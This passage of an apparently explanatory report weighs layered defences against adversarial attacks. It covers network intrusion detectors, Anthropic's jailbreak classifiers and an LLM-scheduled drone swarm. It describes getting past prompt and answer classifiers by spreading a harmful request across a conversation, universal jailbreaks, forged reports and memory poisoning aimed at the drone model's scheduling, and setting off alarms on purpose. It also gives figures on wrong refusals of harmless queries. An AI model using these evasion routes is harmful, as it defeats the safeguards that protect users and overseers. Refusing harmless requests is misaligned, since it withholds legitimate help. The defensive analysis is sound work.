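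Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, did try to attack their whole system. The system combines three signals into one suspicion score: how uncertain six models are about a record, how much they disagree, and how far the record lies from normal traffic. Records that the models classify confidently and with little disagreement skip the later stages, as 76.5% of records did in tests.

AMDS raised average accuracy across seven kinds of attack from 80.9% for the six models alone to 84.8%. Most of the gain came from an attack that adds random noise to every field, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8%. Accuracy fell slightly under gradient attacks, and from 98.3% to 96.3% on unaltered traffic. On a second dataset, AMDS made almost no difference. Sorting the records raised the processing time from 0.16 to 0.20 milliseconds per record, so the shortcut did not save time.

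For the adaptive test, Olukola and Rahimi assumed an attacker who knew the full design, and tried two searches for records that would fool the models while keeping a low suspicion score. They report that the better search succeeded 4.2% of the time and left AMDS 94.4% accurate. But the six models were 95.8% accurate on the same records without AMDS, so the attack hardly worked even on the undefended system. For both searches, the reported success rate equals the undefended models' error rate, so the success rates may not describe AMDS at all.

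Neither search lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that an attacker cannot easily reduce all three signals and still fool the models. But a poor search would also fail, as Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the dropout detector did. An attack designed for AMDS might aim for records that all six models confidently classify as benign, because these would take the shortcut and never receive a score.

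The detection rates are also puzzling. Olukola and Rahimi tuned the alarm to flag 10% of genuine traffic, but in four of the five tests it flagged 5% or less of the attacked records. Flagging 10% of records at random would have caught more of them. For one of these attacks, the system flagged only 2.4% of the records, yet they report an AUC of 0.94. A detection rate that low at a 10% false-alarm rate would limit the AUC to about 0.90, so the two figures must come from different set-ups.

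Such gaps are common in research on tabular data. Of the 53 attack studies in the tabular review, 19 tested no defence, another 15 mentioned defences without testing any, 15 tested one, and only 4 tested several. The count is incomplete because the review left out papers mainly about defences, but tests of attacks on a complete layered system still appear to be rare.

### A language-model developer's classifiers

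Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, has published unusually detailed figures for a layered system in commercial use. The system is meant to stop *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. All the figures below come from Anthropic.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that together they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000.

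Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past separate prompt and answer classifiers by arranging a conversation so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the prompt. Testers then found less than half as many serious flaws per query. The single layer did better because it could compare the prompt with the answer, much as comparing a gauge with a flow meter can catch what separate range checks miss.

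The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, so Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A smaller classifier screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flagged conversation gets a second check instead of a refusal. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage, which would have been too much to refuse outright.

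If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the smaller one uses a third of that, and the larger one runs on only a tenth of conversations, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 units per conversation. An attacker needs to get past only one of the two stages, so the researchers set the first to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the language model already computes while it writes. The second stage combines this probe with a separate classifier. The probe and the classifier appear to catch partly different attacks, which is some evidence that layers can complement each other even when they judge the same conversation.

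Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious flaws | Queries by testers | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 67 |
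| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 100 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 19 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 2.5 |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation required. Over a month of traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At a million harmless conversations a day, a fall from 0.38% to 0.05% would cut wrong refusals from 3,800 to 500 a day, although the two rates come from different models and samples.

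The savings are much clearer than the gain in security. If the final system were only as secure as the original pair of classifiers, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as secure as the exchange classifier, they would find one or none almost half the time. The questions and the rewards for testers also changed between versions.

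Unlike the network systems, this one faced people who spent over 1,700 hours trying to defeat all of it. None of them found a single method that got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Testers in the paid programme had not found one for the two-stage cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts did find *universal jailbreaks* for it, which are methods that work on most questions in a dangerous field. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. Even successful attackers may get worse answers. Two methods for evading the original classifiers cut the model's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

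### Hardening the model, or using other inputs

Even if valid inputs are dangerous, hardening the model may be a better use of money than adding a second layer. In Soltani and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised detection by 14 to 18 percentage points, while the second layer raised it by at most 5. But in Olukola and Rahimi's tests, adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 80.9% to 80.3%, perhaps because they trained on PGD and the models' worst errors came from random noise and small shifts in every field.

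Hardening also works only if the right answer can be worked out from the input. Training cannot teach the tank's controller to stop the pump when the gauge reads 5 metres, because at that reading it should usually keep pumping.

The other alternative is to depend less on inputs that strangers control. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks, mostly from a MITRE collection, and argues that many pose little risk, either because the attacker would not have achieved any realistic goal or because researchers carried out the attack and it is unclear who else would want to. For such cases, the paper suggests changes to the design of the whole system, which it argues are a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

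A lender could get income figures from employers and ignore the stated purpose of the loan. It would lose any information about repayment that honest answers provide, but nobody could gain by choosing "home improvement". A mechanical float in the tank, which would itself count as a layer, could cut the pump's power at 9.8 metres without using the network. The attacker could still disrupt the water supply but could no longer make the tank overflow by forging reports. An email filter or intrusion detector has fewer such options because its whole task is to judge input from strangers.

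## A five-layer defence measured layer by layer, and what to do after an alarm

Most research on these defences counts how many attacks they detect. Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, also measured how well the system did its job after detection. Their preprint simulates drones that collect data from sensors on the ground, with a language model deciding which sensors they serve. Two of the defences they tried caught every forged report, yet the drones performed worse than with no defence.

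### A language model that schedules drones

*From Prompts to Protection* (2025) explains that the scheduling is difficult because while a drone collects data from one sensor, others may run out of storage. In the paper's system, a language model receives each sensor's queue length and signal quality, writes a schedule, and then gets the resulting data loss as feedback.

In the simulation by Homaei and colleagues, three drones collect data from twenty sensors in a square 100 metres wide. A run has 30 steps of five seconds each. Each sensor can store 60 packets, starts with 21 and gains an average of 2.6 per step. A successful visit collects up to 24. The drones fly fixed routes, and at each step a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, assigns each drone a sensor. For each sensor, the model receives the number of stored packets, the remaining battery energy, and the loss of signal strength between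 the sensor and the nearest drone. The penalty for a run is the number of packets lost to full storage plus the number of failed transmissions. Without an attack, it averaged 39.9.

*LLM-Centric Agentic AI for UAV Swarms* (Emami, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) describes the *priority manipulation attack* on this kind of scheduler. The attacker multiplies or divides the reported figures by a factor κ to make some sensors look urgent and others look as if they can wait. Some of these researchers also worked on the defence.

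Suppose sensor A has 48 packets and 10 joules of energy left, while sensor B has 12 packets and 42 joules. With κ = 3, the attacker reports 16 packets and 30 joules for A, and 36 packets and 14 joules for B. All four figures are within the sensors' limits of 60 packets and 50 joules. The model is then likely to send a drone to B while A overflows.

The attack multiplied the cost by 14.2 in the earlier work but by 3.13 in this simulation. When Homaei and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple fixed scheduler, the factor rose to 13.8. They conclude that the earlier scheduler probably followed the reports more greedily, and that the attack was no stronger.

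### Five layers and the attackers who pass them

The first layer checks a report's origin and range. Each report carries a message authentication code and a counter, so an attacker on the link who lacks the key cannot alter or replay it unnoticed. The range for signal loss comes from physics. It runs from 73.44 decibels, for a sensor directly below a drone, to 97.21, for one at the opposite corner with an obstructed view. An attacker can therefore scale the signal loss by at most

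97.21 / 73.44 = 1.324

In practice the limit averaged 1.019, because genuine readings occupied a small part of the range. Homaei and colleagues had to widen the range slightly to allow for noise. Without that margin, 23% of genuine signal-loss readings would have been rejected.

Backlog and energy have a lower limit of zero, so the attacker can divide them by any factor and they still pass. B's inflated backlog of 36 also passes. An attacker who takes over the software module that compiles the reports also gets its key, and can then send all these figures with a valid code.

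A second layer therefore compares the reports with evidence from outside that module. It predicts signal loss from the drones' routes and the sensors' positions, and energy from the previous report and the work the sensor has done since. For example, a sensor that had 40 joules and then sent 24 packets should have 31.55 joules left, because sending them uses 8.4 joules and staying on uses 0.05. The layer also compares energy over five steps, so small false changes cannot add up unnoticed.

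The alarm sounds when the residual for signal loss exceeds 1.877 decibels. The smallest factor that should always set it off is

73.44 / (73.44 − 1.877) = 1.026

Homaei and colleagues set this threshold using separate runs without attacks. In the tests, detection was 10% at a factor of 1.01 and 77% at 1.02, and reached 100% at the predicted limit.

New packets arrive at random, so the second layer has no prediction for the backlog. An attacker who knows this can leave the other figures alone and falsify only the backlog. The third layer responds by calculating how many packets must have arrived:

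arrivals = new backlog − (old backlog − packets collected)

In the simulation, between 0 and 4 packets arrive at each step. Suppose a sensor has 36 packets, a drone collects 24, and 2 arrive, which leaves 14. An attacker who multiplies these counts by 1.5 reports 54 and then 21, which implies 21 − 30 = −9 arrivals, which is impossible. Any factor above 24 / (24 − 4) = 1.2 implies negative arrivals after a full collection. A smaller factor above 1 implies more than 4 arrivals whenever 4 packets arrive at a sensor that no drone has just served.

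This check needs a known limit on arrivals, which a real sensor may not have. It also needs the number of packets collected to come from the drones' own receipts, because an attacker who could falsify that number as well could make the two agree.

The most informed attacker knows all these checks and keeps changes to signal loss and backlog small enough to pass them. The fourth layer examines the resulting schedule instead of the reports. Any two sensors together may take at most 15 of the 36 assignments in 12 steps, and no sensor may wait more than 18 steps. If a schedule breaks either rule, the layer sends a drone to the longest-waiting sensor within reach. It takes the waiting times from the record of visits, so false reports cannot influence the correction.

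*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) also argues for checking the whole plan. In its example, three drones and a ground vehicle must watch two sectors, and an attacker plants text in the information their language models retrieve. If the models then sent every vehicle to Sector B, each assignment would be valid on its own, but Sector A would be unwatched.

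The fifth layer keeps a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. It also provides the *fallback*, a simpler scheduler without a language model, which takes over when at least four of the last five steps (more than 60%) have triggered a check. The fallback multiplies each sensor's last accepted backlog by the time since its last visit, and gives priority to the sensors within reach that score highest. A sensor with 20 packets and a wait of nine steps scores 180, ahead of one with 40 packets and a wait of two steps, which scores 80. The language model gets control back after three clean steps in a row.

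### What the layers did to the cost

Homaei and colleagues ran each combination 30 times, with the same packet arrivals for every combination. Costs in the table are relative to an undefended run without an attack, which has a cost of 1. The last column shows how often all three drones followed exactly the schedule the attacker wanted, which would happen by chance once in 8,000 steps.

| Attacker | Active layers | Relative cost | Attacker's schedule followed |
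|---|---|---|---|
| On the link | none | 3.13 | 6.6% |
| On the link | code and range | 5.61 | 0.1% |
| On the link | code and range, fallback | 2.24 | 0.2% |
| On the link | schedule repair | 2.33 | 6.9% |
| On the link | code and range, schedule repair | 4.14 | 0.0% |
| In the reporting module | code and range | 3.16 | 7.0% |
| In the reporting module | code and range, cross-check | 5.51 | 0.2% |
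| In the reporting module | code and range, cross-check, fallback | 2.24 | 0.2% |
| In the reporting module | all five | 2.24 | 0.2% |
| Falsifies only backlog | code and range, cross-check | 0.97 | 0.1% |
| Falsifies only backlog | all five | 1.02 | 0.1% |
| Fully informed, without a copy of the model | all five | 1.02 | 0.0% |
| Fully informed, with a copy of the model | all five | 1.08 | 0.1% |
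| None | all five | 1.03 | – |

Without a defence, the attack added 85 to the cost, roughly 5% of the about 1,560 packets the sensors produce in a run. The first layer alone made no detectable difference against the attacker in the reporting module. When Homaei and colleagues added the cross-check, that attacker lost control of the schedule, but the cost rose from 3.16 to 5.51.

Schedule repair alone removed 37.5% of the extra cost, although it detected no forgeries. The limit on waiting triggered every repair, because the attack changed which sensors the drones neglected without concentrating their visits on a few. Schedule repair brought the cost to 2.33, which is about as good as the 2.24 from catching every forgery and then using the fallback, given how much the cost varied between runs.

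### Why detection made things worse

When a check rejects a report, the software substitutes the last report it accepted. These attacks lasted for the whole run, so the software kept using the same old report. As a result, a sensor still looked full just after a drone had emptied it, or half empty when it was about to overflow.

A sensor that no drone visits fills up after 15 steps and then loses 2.6 packets per step, or 39 by the end of the run. That is about as many packets as are lost in an entire run without an attack.

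The forged reports were probably more useful to the model than the old ones, because a backlog multiplied by three still rises when packets arrive and falls after a visit. The attacker also left some sensors' figures unchanged, but the software discards those correct figures too when the authentication code fails.

Rejections also led to further rejections, because the record the cross-check used for comparison was itself a substitute. Homaei and colleagues attribute only about one in fifteen of the cross-check's rejections to the current forgery.

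The fallback also uses old backlog figures, but multiplies them by waiting times from the drones' own records. A neglected sensor's score therefore keeps rising until a drone visits. The fallback controlled the drones for about 93% of steps, but the cost was still more than twice that of a clean run. When the attack in the reporting module began at step 10 instead of step 1, the relative cost fell from 2.24 to 1.48. The later start made the attack 30% shorter but reduced the added cost by about 60%, perhaps because the last accepted report was more recent.

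### What the low figures prove

The most informed attackers kept their changes tiny, so the costs of 1.02 to 1.08 against them are limited evidence for the full defence. The one who falsified only backlogs multiplied them by just 1.0055, which turns 40 packets into 40.2. The cost under that attack stayed at 0.97 even without the queue check, schedule repair or fallback, so this test does not show that those layers stopped anything. Homaei and colleagues acknowledge that the test confirms their calculated limits without checking them independently, and they do not report how the damage grows with larger factors.

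An attacker who does not mind being detected can do more harm. With all five layers active, tripling the figures in the reporting module raised the cost to 2.24, far more than any of the careful attacks did. The defence prevents large hidden changes, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the data collection does not need to hide.

The average of 1.08 also hides two bad runs. In that test the attacker had a copy of the language model, tried eight possible reports at each step and sent the most damaging one. It did less damage than the attacker without a copy in 14 of 30 runs, but added 47 and 57 packets in two others. Schedule repair did not intervene in either of those two. The attacker searched only one step ahead, so one that planned further might cause such runs more often.

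Another attacker planted a false record in the model's memory of past decisions. No layer detected it, although the cost did not rise.

The limits on distortion also depend on the site being small and precisely known. In a square two kilometres wide, the range check would allow signal loss to change by a factor of up to 1.654 instead of 1.324. If buildings or trees made the signal predictions wrong by a typical 4 decibels, the cross-check would accept distortions of up to 14. Nobody has tried the defence on real drones.

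It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. In a side test without an attack, the simple fixed scheduler had a cost of 34.4 packets, compared with the model's 39.9, though the scheduler's cost under attack was 474. A scheduler that always served the sensor with the longest wait would need no reports, so this attack could not affect it. Homaei and colleagues did not compare their system with such a scheduler, and never tested the fallback for a whole run without an attack.

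### Holding a value, predicting it, or dropping the sensor

A controller usually needs an immediate substitute for whatever it rejects, because the drones have to collect from some sensor in the next five seconds. A lender who doubts an application, by contrast, can reject it and ask for a payslip.

The last accepted value is a good substitute for a single bad reading, and the PLC coding practices also recommend it as an option. But at the tank, where the pump raises the level by 1 cm a minute, a held reading is wrong by 1 cm after one minute and by 60 cm after an hour.

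Holding values also helps an attacker who can only block readings. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) studies attackers who interfere with the wiring inside a drone to withhold or delay chosen readings. They aim to crash the drone or push it off course without setting off its monitor. The simplest version of that monitor looks for large jumps between consecutive readings, which a held value doesn't produce.

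A prediction stays accurate for longer than a frozen reading. With the 1% error assumed earlier, the tank's predictor is wrong by only 0.6 cm after an hour. Homaei and colleagues suggest replacing a rejected signal-loss figure with one calculated from the drones' positions, but have not tested this. A frozen figure could be wrong by up to 3.13 decibels, compared with ordinary measurement noise of 0.5 decibels.

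Backlogs probably matter more, and the software could estimate those too, by adding 2.6 packets per step to the last reported figure and subtracting what the drones' receipts show they collected. A sensor that last reported 21 packets and had no visit for ten steps would have an estimated backlog of 47. The true figure could be anywhere from 21 to 60, but the estimate would at least show that the sensor was filling up.

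If only some sensors are under attack, the controller can keep using the rest. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes DeLorean, a system that traces errors in a vehicle's estimated motion back to the sensors that caused them and removes only those sensors from the control loop. In tests on four real and two simulated vehicles, 93% of missions under attack succeeded.

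Dropping a sensor after every alarm would discard good sensors, because some alarms are false. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes tracking the probability that each sensor is under attack, and testing a sensor further when its status is uncertain. Suppose 1% of sensors are under attack, and a detector flags 80% of readings from those sensors and 5% of readings from the others. If the detector's errors are independent, the probability that a sensor is under attack is 14% after one alarm, 72% after two in a row and 98% after three. A controller that waited for the third alarm would rarely drop a good sensor, but it would use the suspect readings until then.

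*SpecGuard* (2024) presents a method for keeping a robotic vehicle within its mission's rules while it recovers from an attack. The method recovered the vehicle in 92% of attacks on a single sensor. In the other 8%, the vehicle ended more than five metres from its target but did not crash. When the attacker falsified the satellite position and the gyroscope together, the vehicle broke the mission's rules in 24% of 600 runs, almost twice the rate for one sensor. This kind of recovery needs enough sensors that the attacker has not falsified, and the tank has none left once its only gauge is falsified.

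### Handing over to a simpler controller

A survey, *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), distinguishes *shallow* recovery, which needs no special controller, from *deep* recovery, which switches to a controller built for recovery. It found relatively few papers on either from 2014 to 2023.

Deep recovery resembles the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could use complex software without trusting it completely. A complex controller runs the system in normal conditions, while a simple one, which engineers can check thoroughly, stands by. A switch hands over control while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. If the tank's pump needed two minutes to stop, and the level rose by 1 cm a minute, the switch would have to act by the time the level reached 9.98 metres to prevent an overflow at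 10.

This switch works whether or not an attack has been detected. *A Data-Driven Safety Preserving Control Architecture for Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) simulates an attacker who alters a controller's commands and suppresses the alarm. The attack began at step 95, and the detector flagged it at step 96, but the attacker falsified the warning. At step 104, the plant was one step from possibly breaking its safety limits, and an emergency controller took over. It brought the plant back to a safe region by step 115, after the attack had ended, and the ordinary controller resumed.

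But the switch needs a true measurement of the system's state. At the tank, an attacker who falsely reports a level of 5 metres would prevent the switch from acting when the water reaches 9.98 metres. The mechanical float described earlier avoids this problem because it responds to the water itself.

The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. According to *CyFence* (2025), the choice is easy for a car's anti-lock brakes, because the response is always to stop the car. For robots that work with people, the best response changes from moment to moment, so the paper suggests a complete shutdown. It also recommends a backup controller. That would help if the attacker had altered the first controller, but both controllers may make the same mistake if they receive the same false reading.

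*Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems* (2018) proposes a safe mode that disables every action the controller can prevent, but notes that even this may not keep the system out of unsafe states. For example, stopping the pump does not stop rain from filling an open tank. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) notes that the way back to normal operation can pass through states in which the attacker can interfere again, so its method searches for recovery sequences that avoid those states.

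### Asking a person

An operator can find evidence the software doesn't have, for example by checking the tank with a dipstick, but only if there is time. The simulated drone mission lasts two and a half minutes, with a new schedule every five seconds, so a person could at most decide whether to stop it. The chemical reactor that Azzam and colleagues simulated took 34 hours to overflow, so a warning could give staff time to check the level and save the controllers' settings, which they could lose if the attack succeeded.

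### Causing alarms on purpose

An attacker who knows how a system responds to an alarm may want to set one off. In the drone experiment, an attacker on the link could not forge a report without the key, but could make the authentication code fail by changing a single bit. With the first layer alone, the software would correctly reject each altered report but hold an old one for as long as the attacker continued, which is the situation that raised the cost to 5.61.

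The fallback reduces this harm, but an attacker can exploit its rules too. It starts only when more than 60% of the last five steps have triggered a check. An attacker who spoils three reports in every five would stay at 60%, and the language model would keep using reports up to 15 seconds old. This would probably do much less harm than a permanent freeze. An attacker who preferred the fallback could spoil four reports to start it, and then one in every three to prevent the three clean steps that would end it. Because an attacker could force the system into the fallback at will and keep it there, engineers need to know how well the fallback performs when nothing else is wrong.

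On a vehicle, the response to an alarm may itself cause damage. A drone that lands whenever it detects false readings could come down on a road or in a lake. An attacker who could not steer the drone could still choose when it lands by setting off the alarm.

Attackers can also overload human reviewers. If a lender's staff need five minutes for each suspicious application, an attacker who submits a thousand of them uses up about 83 hours of work, and a real fraud may get less attention. If a query detector compares uploads across all accounts, an attacker who could guess which picture honest users were about to upload could send it first, and the detector would reject the honest uploads as repeats.

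Operators may respond to a flood of alarms by making the detector less sensitive. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* notes that this gives a stealthy attacker more room to act undetected. At the tank, raising the CUSUM's allowance from 0.5 to 0.75 cm would increase the total residual an attacker could accumulate in an eight-hour shift from 245 to 365 cm. An attacker could therefore cause alarms for a few weeks until the operator raises the allowance, then begin a slow attack that the old setting would have caught.
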